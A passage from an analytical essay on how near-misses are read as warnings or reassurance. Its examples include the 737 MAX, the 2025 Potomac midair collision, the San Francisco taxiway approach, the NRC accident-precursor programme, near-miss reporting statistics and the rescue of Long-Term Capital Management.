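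The captain may have thought he had described the faults and that the engineers would find their common cause. He could not have named MCAS, because he did not know it existed. But he could have written that the nose repeatedly dropped until he used the cut-out switches, and both the engineers and the next crew would have learned a great deal from that.

The Jakarta Post (2018) reported that the investigators also found at least six malfunctions logged on the aircraft's flights since 26 October. One investigator said that an aircraft with repeated faults in so short a time should get special treatment before flying again. Lion Air's president director, Edward Sirait, denied that the aircraft had been having problems.

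The successful flight may have done harm a second time by making the fault seem manageable. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure the first crew had eventually used, and allowed the 737 MAX to keep flying while Boeing changed the software. This relied on other crews recognising the fault and switching off the motor in time. The only crew known to have done so had three pilots in the cockpit. In an internal analysis in December 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause around 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor but could not regain control, and another 157 people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

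### Helicopters along the Potomac

Thousands of flights that ended safely at Washington's Reagan National Airport gave warning of a midair collision before one occurred. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with a regional jet that was about to land, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

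Six weeks later the NTSB published counts of earlier encounters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those encounters, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in that period.

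Most of the crews in the wider figure were probably never in danger, since aircraft near a busy airport are often within a mile of each other. The 85 closest encounters are more worrying, as is another NTSB finding, that a helicopter set off an airliner's collision alarm at least once a month from 2011 to 2024.

The helicopter pilots usually kept the aircraft apart through visual separation, in which they told the controller that they could see the airliner and would stay clear of it. This left little room for error, because a helicopter at the 200-foot limit on the route along the river's eastern bank could pass only about 75 feet beneath a jet descending normally towards Runway 33. On the night of the collision the Black Hawk was above that limit, probably because its altimeters gave the crew inaccurate readings. The jet's collision-avoidance system did not instruct its pilots to climb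 because it does not issue such instructions so close to the ground.

The 85 encounters could have given a rough estimate of the danger. An observer who started out knowing as little as B would put the chance that the next one would end in a collision at 1 in 87. With about 26 such encounters a year, that implies a collision roughly every three years. This estimate is too pessimistic, since helicopters had used the route for decades without a collision. But even a tenth of that rate would have been a good reason to examine a route so close to a runway.

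The FAA did not make that examination in time. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) quotes the probable cause, in which the board first faults the FAA's placement of the helicopter route. The board also faulted the agency for not regularly reviewing its routes and data, not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision there, and relying too heavily on visual separation. It found problems with the control tower's workload and with what the Army had told its pilots about altimeter errors. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the weaknesses were visible in safety data long before the accident.

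Each pilot or controller saw only a few of the 85 encounters, all of which had ended well, and could reasonably regard passing close to a helicopter as a normal part of working at National. If the people who could have counted all the encounters never did, they need not have formed any opinion about them, reassuring or otherwise. Confidential reporting, the remedy of the 1970s, would not have solved this, because the FAA already had much of the information.

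After the collision, the FAA closed the stretch of the helicopter route nearest the airport. It now keeps helicopters on urgent missions away from airliners there, and controllers may no longer rely on visual separation between helicopters and airliners within five miles of the airport. In January 2026, the FAA made these restrictions a formal rule.

Changes elsewhere have been slower. The NTSB's final meeting that month produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft is at the top of the list, as described in FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*. Most aircraft already have to broadcast their position, but they do not have to carry the receiver. The board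 had been asking for that requirement for nearly two decades. The Senate passed a bill to require the receiver in December 2025, but the bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House the following February.

### San Francisco, where no crash followed

In July 2017, the pilots of Air Canada Flight 759 almost landed on a taxiway at San Francisco where four airliners were waiting to take off. It was nearly midnight, and the left-hand runway of the airport's two parallel runways was closed and dark. The crew expected to see both runways lit and to land on the right-hand one. They mistook the open runway for the left-hand one and the taxiway beside it for the right-hand one. The notice of the closure was in their paperwork among many others, but neither pilot had it in mind.

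The Air Canada pilots had asked the controller whether the runway was clear, because they could see lights on it, and he said it was. A pilot on the taxiway then asked over the radio where their aircraft was going, and another crew turned on their landing lights. The Air Canada pilots began to climb just before the controller told them to. They had come down to about 60 feet above the ground, not much higher than the tail of a large airliner, and had already flown over the first aircraft in the queue. More than 1,000 people were aboard the five aircraft.

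A few people prevented the collision by realising in time that something looked wrong. No designed safeguard stopped the landing. The airport's radar display could warn a controller that two aircraft were about to collide on a runway, but it was not set up to detect one lining up with a taxiway.

The NTSB investigated the event almost as thoroughly as it would have a crash. The FAA stopped allowing visual approaches at San Francisco at night when a neighbouring runway was closed, so crews had to use instruments to guide them to the correct runway. It also changed how it staffed the tower late at night, and later added software at many airports that alerts controllers when an aircraft is heading for a taxiway. The NTSB also asked for clearer notices to pilots, but that change took much longer.

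San Francisco has had no crash of this kind since. The new safeguards may have prevented one, or there might have been none anyway, since crews had landed there for decades without hitting a queue of aircraft. It is often hard to show that heeding a warning made a difference, because when the remedy works, nothing happens, and sceptics can say that nothing would have happened without it.

The response was still reasonable, because the changes were a small burden compared with the possible loss, and the case for them did not depend on knowing exactly how likely another such approach was. The FAA could have justified moving the helicopter route in Washington on the same grounds.

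### Looking back from the crash

People remember the Windsor close call because of the Paris crash, and United's close call at Dulles because of the crash of TWA 514. Few people outside Lion Air would have heard of the flight from Bali if the next flight had landed safely, and nobody would have published a count of helicopter encounters at Washington so soon if there had been no collision. Choosing close calls because a crash followed makes it seem that close calls lead to crashes far more often than they do.

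After a close call, people ask how likely it is that something worse will follow. Answering that requires counting how many close calls led to a crash, rather than how many crashes followed a close call. Suppose an industry has 1,000 serious close calls and 10 crashes in ten years, and 9 of the crashes follow a close call of the same kind. Fewer than one in a hundred close calls led to a crash, but a historian who starts from the crashes will find a warning before nine in ten of them, and may well conclude that close calls are excellent predictors.

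Minor incidents can far outnumber serious ones. The NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport before the 2025 collision there. Airlines had reported more than a hundred problems with DC-10 cargo doors before one blew out near Windsor, Ontario, in 1972, and most of those problems had only delayed departures.

Investigators add to the effect because they search old logs, memos and radar data after a crash, but nobody searches as thoroughly after a safe landing. Books are therefore unlikely to mention an engineer who wrote a memo warning about a part that never failed.

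Case histories also leave out successes. When an airline corrects a chart or replaces a latch after a close call, no crash follows to make anyone look back at it. A collection of disasters therefore makes regulators and companies look worse at learning than they are, and close calls look more ominous. The San Francisco near-miss only partly corrects for this, because it became famous for how many people nearly died. To measure how often close calls lead to crashes, or how much airlines learn from them, researchers also have to count the uneventful cases and allow for unreported ones.

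The cases are much better evidence of how warnings get lost. The FAA left the DC-10's repair to the manufacturer, United had no way to tell TWA, a captain omitted the most important part of his flight from the log, and officials in Washington did not examine data they already had. Investigators documented each of these failures, which would have been failures even if luck had prevented a crash.

A close call can deserve attention even when the chance of disaster is low. If one in a hundred close calls led to a crash that killed 300 people, the average would be three deaths per close call, which would justify spending a good deal on a support plate or some vents. Officials at Washington could not have investigated 13 encounters a day individually, but they did not need to, because many of the most dangerous ones came from a single route that they could have moved.

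## What counts of near-misses show in reactors and airlines

Case histories can't show how often a near-miss leads to disaster, because writers usually choose them after the disaster. Counting accidents is not much better when accidents are rare. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) gives an average of 11.8 fatal airliner accidents a year from 2020 to 2024. Chance alone could easily produce a year with 8 or a year with 16, so a regulator might wait a long time to learn that flying had become more dangerous. Near-misses are far more common, and a large count of them should at least give a good estimate of r, the rate of initiating events. Whether counting also helps to estimate q, the chance that the safeguards fail, is less clear.

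### How the NRC scores an event

American nuclear plants must tell the NRC whenever they depart from their licence conditions or a safety function fails. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes compliance as virtually absolute, because NRC inspectors work at every plant and the penalties are severe. The NRC has searched these reports for accident precursors since 1979.

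For each candidate, analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with the failure and branches at each safeguard that could stop it. They treat whatever failed in the real event as certain to fail, and give every other safeguard its usual chance of failing. They multiply the probabilities along each route that ends in core damage, then add the results to get the event's score, called the conditional core damage probability. If a safeguard was broken but wasn't needed, the analysts also estimate how likely an initiating event was while the safeguard was out of order.

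*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana on 21 March 2024. A main transformer failed and burned, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire damaged a second transformer that should have supplied grid power to one set of safety equipment, so a diesel generator powered that equipment instead. The valves feeding water to the steam generators did not adjust automatically, so the operators had to reduce the flow by hand. The plant's fire brigade put the fire out in 41 minutes.

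The analysts took the shutdown and the loss of the second transformer as given, then asked how the core could have been damaged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the diesel generator fails one time in 50, the other set of safety equipment one time in 100, and the operators' attempts to restore power one time in 30. The probability that all three fail is then 1 in 150,000. The analysts' real figure, for all the ways the core could have been damaged, was 6 in a million, or about 1 in 170,000.

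Waterford's fire did not count as a precursor. For an initiating event, the threshold is one in a million or the score the plant would get for losing its normal means of removing heat with no chance of recovery, whichever is higher. Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. In July 2024 a reactor at the South Texas plant lost power from the grid, and that event counted even though it scored only 4 in a million. A tally of precursors can therefore leave out an event that scored higher than one it includes.

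### Two estimates from one record

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) presented the programme's first results. Minarick and Kukielka started with about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, studied 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, 52 of which had a score of at least one in a thousand. They estimated that severe core damage had been occurring at a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, which would mean one every three to eight years in a fleet of 70 reactors.

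INPO, which the utilities had founded after Three Mile Island, assembled a team to check this work. It concluded in September 1982 that the estimate was about thirty times too high, which would mean at most about one such accident a century for the same fleet.

*Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), a memo from the NRC's head of research, compares the two sets of figures event by event. An event that destroyed the core counts as one accident, and a near-miss counts as a fraction of one.

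| | 1982 study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco loss of instruments, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, all events | 4.5 | 0.76 |
| The same, without these three events | 0.5 | 0.12 |

Nearly half of the difference between the totals comes from Three Mile Island, although nobody disputed that the accident had happened. The 1982 study counted one accident in 432 reactor-years. INPO counted one in about 1,500, because it included reactors abroad and the years up to 1982. Including that extra experience is fair only if one also searches it for other events, which INPO did not do. Minogue cites a paper that lists some of those events.

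Most of the remaining difference comes from Browns Ferry, where a fire damaged electrical cables, and Rancho Seco, where instruments lost power and the steam generators dried out. INPO considered the operators much more likely to find other ways to cool the core. They did so both times, but one success at each plant doesn't show whether a crew in that position would succeed 61 percent of the time or 99.6 percent. The dispute over Browns Ferry was largely about how often such improvisation works, and the other 168 precursors could not settle it.

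INPO's complaint that the event trees were too general was better supported. The owner of the La Crosse plant in Wisconsin said that the study was based on a misunderstanding of its equipment, and the laboratory responsible for the study admitted errors. Correcting them cut one event's score from about 1 in 55 to about 1 in 8,000.

Minogue thought INPO had arrived at its factor of thirty by leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the scores of the other events. When he compared like with like, he found a factor of between four and seven. INPO's own figures then imply one accident about every 19 years across 70 reactors. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety expected large differences to remain even if both groups used the same event trees, because so much depended on judgement.

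### A long list and a few large events

One accident in 432 reactor-years, Three Mile Island, gives a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, which is within the range that Minarick and Kukielka reached after studying 169 events. The three largest events account for almost nine-tenths of their rate, so any doubt about how they treated those three is also a reason to doubt the total.

William Cottrell, who directed the centre that did the study, acknowledged this in its preface. He asked whether anyone could say if an accident like Three Mile Island would have happened every 4 years or every 100 under the conditions of early 1979. He thought the estimate might be two or three times too low, or as much as a hundred times too high.

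Without the three events, the study's estimate is close to the risk assessments that engineers had calculated for individual plants, which averaged about 0.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Minogue thought it reasonable to leave the events out because plants had since been repaired to prevent a repetition. That makes sense for forecasting how the repaired plants will perform, but it is a poor way to test whether the risk assessments had been right. Engineers make repairs after every serious accident, so they could always find a reason to leave out the worst one.

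American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another accident like Three Mile Island. Even the lower rate in the 1982 study implies about seven. That rate clearly did not continue, but this doesn't prove the study wrong. Minarick and Kukielka were estimating the danger in the 1970s, and they expected the changes made after the accident to reduce it considerably. Their estimate may have been too high, or it may have been about right until the plants improved.

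The scores can also be too low. The stuck relief valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 was the clearest warning of Three Mile Island, and engineers at the reactor's supplier had taken it seriously. Yet it is near the bottom of Minogue's list of the 52 most significant events, with a score only slightly above one in a thousand. The score was probably low partly because risk assessments, as Minogue concedes, were poor at modelling operators who make matters worse by switching off a working safeguard.

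Downer and Ramana (2020) argue in *Empires built on sand* that experience cannot confirm the very low failure rates that experts now claim for reactors. The manufacturer of one design put core damage at about once in 1.6 million reactor-years. A fleet of 400 such reactors would need 4,000 years to operate for that long in total. Precursors solve part of this problem, because analysts can check how often feedwater pumps stop or diesel generators fail without waiting for a meltdown. But the estimates become less reliable further along the event tree, where analysts have to extrapolate from what they have observed. Even the 1982 study's figure for the failure of emergency feedwater, an early step on the way to a damaged core, came from just eight events.

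### The decline in precursors

The NRC's annual count of precursors, excluding events during shutdowns, fell from 27 in 1992 to 5 in 1997. This doesn't prove that reactors became safer, and Sattison warns against using the reports to judge the overall trend in risk. In those years the programme adjusted how it selected events and replaced its event trees for broad classes of plant with models of individual plants. Some of the fall may have been real, but it's impossible to tell from the counts how much.

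Hunter reports 10 precursors in 2024 and 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of the 74, both involving a loss of grid power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk. The modern record therefore depends on a few events as much as the 1970s record did.

The rate of precursors showed no statistically significant trend over the decade, and Hunter takes the lack of an increase as a sign that the industry and the NRC are managing risk effectively. The figures can't support that conclusion, because with only about seven precursors a year, the rate would have to roughly double over the decade before the usual test detected a trend. The NRC also has an interest in the result, since by the late 1990s it was judging its own performance partly against a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year.

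### What airlines learned from

A count can also show whether organisations improve after a near-miss. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined the safety records of 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Brigham Young University's *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016) reports that airlines' safety improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but that they learned from near-misses only when the danger was obvious, as with a fire on board or ice on the wings.

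Madsen explains in Georgetown University's article that the near-miss had to belong to a recognised category and that people had to know the category had caused accidents before. Airlines paid less attention to events such as a crew member becoming incapacitated, a faulty cockpit display or poor handling of an aircraft as it slowed after landing.

This fits the hurricane experiments, in which people took more precautions if the account of a near-miss made the possible harm prominent. The airline study has the advantage of using real decisions by organisations with a great deal to lose, but its evidence about causes is weaker. Accidents are partly bad luck, so an airline that has just had one will tend to do better afterwards even if it learns nothing. An accident also brings investigators and new rules, which may force changes the airline would not have made itself. The two universities announced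 the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is hard to tell from their accounts whether the learning prevented many accidents or only a few.

Ignoring apparently harmless events is sometimes reasonable. According to Madsen, crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights, and no airline could investigate them all thoroughly. But a practice can look harmless only because nothing has gone wrong yet. On 5 March 2000, the pilots of a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 made a steep, fast approach, known as a "slam dunk", to a short runway at Burbank, California. Such approaches had worked before. This time the aircraft ran through a metal fence and across a street, and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators thought the same landing on a longer runway would probably not have ended in an accident. That success could have encouraged other crews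 to fly the same kind of approach.

### Eight close calls at Kennedy airport

Madsen and his colleagues cite a month of surveillance data from four airports. At John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York, aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 8 times in 148,883 interactions. This can be read as reassuring, because the rate of about one in 19,000 was the lowest of the four airports and no aircraft collided on the taxiways, or as worrying, because it happened about twice a week.

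Both use the same count, which is good evidence of how often aircraft come this close but very little evidence of how often such an encounter ends in a collision. At 8 a month, Kennedy would have about 96 encounters a year. That would mean about one collision a year if one in 100 led to a collision, or about one a century if one in 10,000 did. A month without a collision is quite likely either way.

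Ten years of similar traffic without a collision would all but rule out the rate of one in 100. But such a record would be nearly as likely at a rate of one in 10,000 as at one in a million. So a large number of near-misses can show whether a danger is very high, but usually not whether a small danger is small enough. The 85 closest encounters at Washington might have shown whether the danger there was very high if anyone had counted them in time.

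### When reports rise

These estimates depend on each count meaning the same thing from year to year. *Incident Data and Aviation Safety* (Oster and Zorn, 1989) describes a case where the meaning changed. The FAA recorded 723 cases in 1983 in which controllers let aircraft get too close to each other or to an obstacle. In 1984 it recorded 1,888. Much of the increase came from a computer program, which controllers called the "snitch patch", that automatically reported aircraft flying too close together between airports. Controllers had previously had some discretion about reporting these cases.

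The controllers then left bigger gaps between aircraft, because their screens made it hard to tell whether two aircraft were slightly more or slightly less than the required five miles apart. In 1986 new software drew a five-mile ring around each aircraft, and controllers could safely reduce the gaps again. Recorded errors fell that year. The measurement and the controllers' response to it had changed more than anything else, but someone who knew only the annual totals might have concluded that air traffic control collapsed in 1984 and then recovered.

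Near midair collisions were no easier to interpret. Pilots reported 475 to the FAA in 1983 and 1,063 in 1987. Over the same years, reports to NASA's confidential system fell from 450 to 371, by Oster and Zorn's figures. They compared these and other counts with actual midair collisions and found no consistent relationship. Among the counts of near midair collisions, the count of encounters the FAA classed as most hazardous matched most closely, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match). But with only five years of data, a correlation that high could easily arise by chance.

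*Near Midair Collisions* (Shuch, 1993) estimates how many such encounters go unreported. Each encounter involves two aircraft, so sometimes both pilots report it. If pilots rarely report, these double reports will be very rare. From 1983 to 1989, NASA's system received 2,680 reports, and both pilots reported in 55 cases. From this overlap, Shuch calculated that there were about 20,000 near midair collisions a year and that NASA received reports of about 2 percent of them.

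His method is clever, but he overlooks that either pilot can make the report. Suppose that each pilot reports with probability p, independently of the other, and that there are n encounters. The expected number of encounters with a single report is then 2np(1 − p), and the expected number with two is np². If the 2,680 reports represent that many separate encounters, p is about 4 percent and n is about 34,000 over the seven years, or 4,900 a year. NASA would have heard about roughly 8 percent of them. The true number of encounters could be higher still, because a frightening encounter makes both pilots more likely to report.

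Shuch also compared the years before and after August 1986, when two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California. He found that reports to NASA rose by 46 percent in 1987 while the estimated number of encounters stayed about the same, as one would expect if the collision had made pilots more willing to report. But his estimates for the two years depend on only 6 and 14 double reports, and Oster and Zorn's figures for the same system show a slight fall in 1987. A rise in reports after a disaster may well reflect a greater willingness to report rather than more near-misses, but these records are too inconsistent to prove it.

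### When backups hide the problem

Accidents can fall for a while even as safety worsens, and even if every accident is recorded. Oster and Zorn explain that aviation relies on backups, so a main system can start failing more often without any immediate increase in crashes. In their example, the odds of an accident worsen from one in three million flights to one in two million. An industry with six million flights a year would then expect three accidents a year instead of two. It would need roughly 20 years of records before and after the change to be reasonably confident that the risk had risen.

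Near-misses should reveal this kind of decline much sooner, because each failure of the main system adds to the count whether or not an accident follows. They are less useful if the backups are deteriorating, because the main system would fail no more often than before and the number of near-misses would hardly change until a backup was needed and failed.

The NRC's programme partly avoids this weakness by counting serious failures of backup equipment even when the equipment wasn't needed. Six of the ten precursors in 2024 involved emergency diesel generators or their ventilation, although one faulty generator accounted for two of the six because it was counted once for each of two reactors. The NRC identified 16 diesel generator precursors from 2022 to 2024, which equals the programme's highest number for any three years. The total number of precursors over the decade, however, was the lowest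 on record.

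## Why one reading prevails over the other

Even a large number of near-misses usually fits both readings. One reading often prevails anyway, at least in the rules, so something besides the evidence must help decide which.

### The cases compared

The table covers five of the cases. It leaves out United's close call near Dulles and Lion Air's flight from Bali because crashes followed too soon for a regulator to respond, within six weeks and within hours respectively. Some entries are judgements, especially those on public fear and later citation.

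| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Flash Crash, 2010 | DC-10 near Windsor, 1972 | San Francisco taxiway, 2017 | Washington helicopters, 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | Presidential commission, NRC, Senate | SEC and CFTC | NTSB | NTSB | Nobody until the 2025 collision |
| Who held the data | Owner, supplier, NRC | Exchanges, CFTC | Manufacturer, airlines | Airline, airport, FAA | FAA |
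| Visible harm | Wrecked reactor, frightened residents | Investors' losses | Minor injuries | None | None |
| Public fear beforehand | Growing | Distrust of finance after 2008 | Little | Little | Little |
| Remedy that let the activity continue | Training, instruments | Pauses, price limits | Support plate, floor vents | Instrument approaches | Moving the route |
| Firms shared the cost of another's failure | Heavily | Partly | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly |
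| Second event | None in the US; Chernobyl abroad | Milder one in 2015 | Paris crash, 1974 | None | Collision, 2025 |
| **Rules** | Warning | Warning about safeguards, reassuring about the market | Reassuring; warning after Paris | Warning | Neither; warning after the collision |
| **Investment** | Unclear | Reassuring | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| **Public opinion** | Warning | Warning, among financial advisers | Little interest before Paris | No clear effect | Little interest before the collision |
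| **Later citation** | Divided | Divided | Warning | Warning | Warning |

In every case, a remedy was available that let the activity continue. That can't explain why regulators acted promptly in some cases and not in others, but it may explain why they so rarely went further. Utilities kept running reactors, firms kept trading at high speed and airlines kept flying DC-10s.

Visible harm is also a poor predictor of which reading prevails. The FAA changed its procedures after the San Francisco approach, which hurt nobody, but left the repair to the manufacturer after a door blew off a plane near Windsor and nearly killed 67 people. A good investigation isn't enough to bring about change either, since the NTSB had recommended the right changes within a month of the Windsor incident.

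The cases do fit a looser pattern, in which regulators tend to act on a warning when somebody has set out the danger plainly and when acting is easy for them or doing nothing has become hard. At San Francisco the FAA mostly had to change its own procedures. The NRC imposed expensive requirements after Three Mile Island while a presidential commission and much of the country were watching. After Windsor a manufacturer would have borne the cost, and few outsiders were watching. At Washington the remedy was easy, but nobody had explained the danger to the people who could move the route.

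Who held the data seems to matter mainly because it affects when the public sees it. Roush studied five technological disasters, including two blackouts in New York, and found that each revealed information the public had not had. At Washington, too, the public saw the counts of close encounters only after the collision.

### Three theories of what follows a crisis

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments change policy when three streams come together: people notice a problem, specialists have a proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable. A "policy window" then opens for a short time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory and explains that a crisis can help by drawing attention to the problem. If Kingdon is right, the quickest reforms after a near-miss should be ones that somebody had already worked out.

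The DC-10 fits this well. FAA staff had drafted a directive on the cargo door in 1972, but the agency didn't issue one until three days after the Paris crash. By then it had known about the problem and the remedy for some 20 months, and only the politics had changed. The Flash Crash fits too. American exchanges had used market-wide circuit breakers since the late 1980s, and the SEC extended the idea to single stocks within five weeks of the crash.

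Kingdon's theory is harder to use in advance. If the FAA had issued its directive in 1972, a historian could have said the mood was favourable then. Unless one can measure the mood separately from the decision, the theory is nearly circular, because it explains a government's action by a readiness inferred from that action.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, tried to define "focusing event" more precisely. In his definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and causes harm or reveals possible harm, concentrated in one place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will get.

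The last part of the definition is particularly useful for near-misses. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was sudden and rare and revealed a serious danger, but only specialists heard about it, and they could let the matter drop. The San Francisco approach was in the newspapers within days. The encounters at Washington were neither rare nor public. DeLeo and colleagues would call them an indicator, a measure that can worsen for years without anyone in government noticing.

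DeLeo and colleagues also report research suggesting that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for change, and that experience has to accumulate first. The two DC-10 accidents are consistent with this, but Three Mile Island and San Francisco are not, unless one counts earlier events that few people knew about.

Birkland doubted that Three Mile Island had achieved much. The publisher's summary of his *After Disaster* contrasts the accident with the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, whose visible damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. Three Mile Island's effects were less tangible and its results less concrete. Yet *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history by the NRC historian Walker, ranks the accident as the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Birkland was mostly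 interested in legislation while Walker was writing about regulation, and the NRC could order new training and instruments without waiting for Congress.

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland adds that interest groups try to expand or contain an issue after such an event, so the outcome depends heavily on which groups are organised. This may be why people still argue over Three Mile Island but not over San Francisco. An organised movement wanted to end nuclear power, but no comparable movement wanted to end air travel, so hardly anyone had reason to argue that a close call proved flying unacceptable.

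Boin, 't Hart and McConnell argue in *Crisis exploitation* (2009) that officials and their critics compete to define what happened, partly to avoid blame and partly to advance policies they already favoured. Some may call the event an unfortunate incident that requires no change, while others may treat it as a threat to a system worth defending or as an opportunity to expose what is wrong with that system. The theory predicts that the rules will depend on who wins, so similar events can have different results.

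The Flash Crash led to a contest of this kind. CME Group praised its own trading pause and blamed other exchanges' rules. *From crisis to reform* (Boin and 't Hart, 2022) identifies this as a common storyline, in which the cause lies outside the speaker's control. In the opposite storyline, the crisis is a symptom of something wrong within the system, which is what Themis Trading argued about the crash. The new rules gave each side part of what it wanted.

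Boin and 't Hart think it is hard to say which reading will prevail. They list the quality of the story, how well it suits the circumstances, the skill of the people telling it and the audience's response. These are plausible influences, but we usually judge how good a story was by whether people believed it, which doesn't help predict the outcome. The theory also has less to explain when the facts leave little to argue about, as after the Paris crash, when nobody could plausibly have called the DC-10's cargo door a minor problem.

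### Finding patterns in five cases

With seven possible explanations and only five cases, it is easy to find a pattern by accident. If each explanation were a yes-or-no question and a coin toss decided the answer for each case, there would be about a 20 percent chance that at least one of the seven matched the outcome in all five cases. Allowing one exception raises the chance to 77 percent.

The cases are not a random sample either. Two are known mainly because a crash followed, so the table makes second events look more common than they are. It probably also makes reform look more common than it is. The rules eventually changed in all five cases, but Boin and 't Hart cite research finding that disasters rarely change disaster policy.

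The cases that suggested a pattern are weak evidence for it. Testing the pattern on a different case is a better check, although whoever tests it on a famous case will already know the outcome.

### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a private investment pool for institutions and wealthy people. It bet on small differences between the prices of similar securities, and made the profits worthwhile by enlarging its bets with borrowed money, which is called **leverage**. Edwards (1999), in *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long Term Capital Management*, puts its capital at about $4.8 billion at the start of 1998. That August it held assets of about $125 billion. A fall of about 4 percent in the value of those assets would have wiped out the capital the fund had in January.

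Russia defaulted on part of its debt in August, and investors around the world rushed into safer assets. The fund lost more than 90 percent of its capital, according to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). The Federal Reserve concluded that a rapid sale of its holdings might threaten already unsettled markets. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the main creditors together, and 14 banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion. They sold the holdings gradually and got their money back.

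The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management worked, and one could see it as orderly and private, since the firms with the most to lose paid for it and taxpayers lost nothing. GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000) reports that officials and bankers familiar with the talks described the New York Fed as an "honest broker", though they were hardly neutral witnesses.

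Edwards asked the more worrying question of what would happen if several funds got into trouble at once, given how much one had alarmed the Federal Reserve. The rescue was improvised, and it depended on the creditors being healthy enough to pay. It was therefore some evidence that sound banks could cope with one failing fund, but almost no evidence that the financial system could cope if many firms, including the banks, were failing together.

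The official report, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), treated the event as a warning but recommended mild remedies. In it, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC named excessive leverage as the main issue. They thought the best defence was market discipline, which means lenders refusing to lend too much to risky borrowers. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* notes that they admitted this discipline sometimes fails. It had just failed with LTCM, whose lenders included some of the world's most sophisticated banks.

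The Working Group also asked Congress to let the SEC and CFTC obtain information from affiliates of the firms they supervised. GAO agreed that the agencies' limited authority made it harder for them to spot a risk like LTCM. At a U.S. House hearing on the report, committee chairman James Leach said it had taken an "extraordinary intervention" to keep the fund solvent and protect the financial system.

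Little came of the proposals that needed legislation. In March 2000 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (2000) was still reporting to Congress on its progress. The next month an international forum of finance officials recommended better risk management and disclosure, but neither endorsed nor ruled out direct regulation of highly leveraged institutions, according to *Hedge Fund Leverage Report Released* (Baker, 2000). A bill to make large hedge funds disclose more never became law, and in December 2000 Congress exempted most privately negotiated derivatives from regulation. The SEC adopted a rule in 2004 requiring hedge fund managers to register, but a court struck it down two years later. By January 2008, when GAO's *Hedge Funds* (2008) appeared, there were many more hedge funds, pension plans were investing in them, and regulators were still trying to strengthen market discipline.

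Two months later Bear Stearns, an investment bank that had refused to contribute to the 1998 rescue, needed a rescue itself. This time private money was not enough, and the New York Fed lent about $29 billion to help another bank buy it. Lehman Brothers failed in September. That month the journalist Roger Lowenstein, who had written a history of LTCM, argued in *The New York Times* that Wall Street had not learned from LTCM. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required most managers of large hedge funds to register with the SEC and report information about their funds' borrowing to regulators.

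The reassessment was only partly fair. The 2008 crisis began with mortgages and spread through banks. Hedge funds were not its main source, so a law aimed at funds like LTCM would have left most of the danger in place. The stronger complaint is that regulators had seen the danger of heavy borrowing and close ties between firms but treated it as a problem with hedge funds, much as Shaffer had treated the DC-10's weakness as a problem with a latch.

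LTCM mostly fits the pattern in the table. Investigators set out the danger clearly, but the public had suffered no visible harm and the economy was booming, so politicians lost little by doing nothing. The rules changed after a second, much larger event. But the pattern is loose enough that it would have been hard to refute. If Congress had acted in 1999, one could have made that fit too by saying that more disclosure was easy to require.

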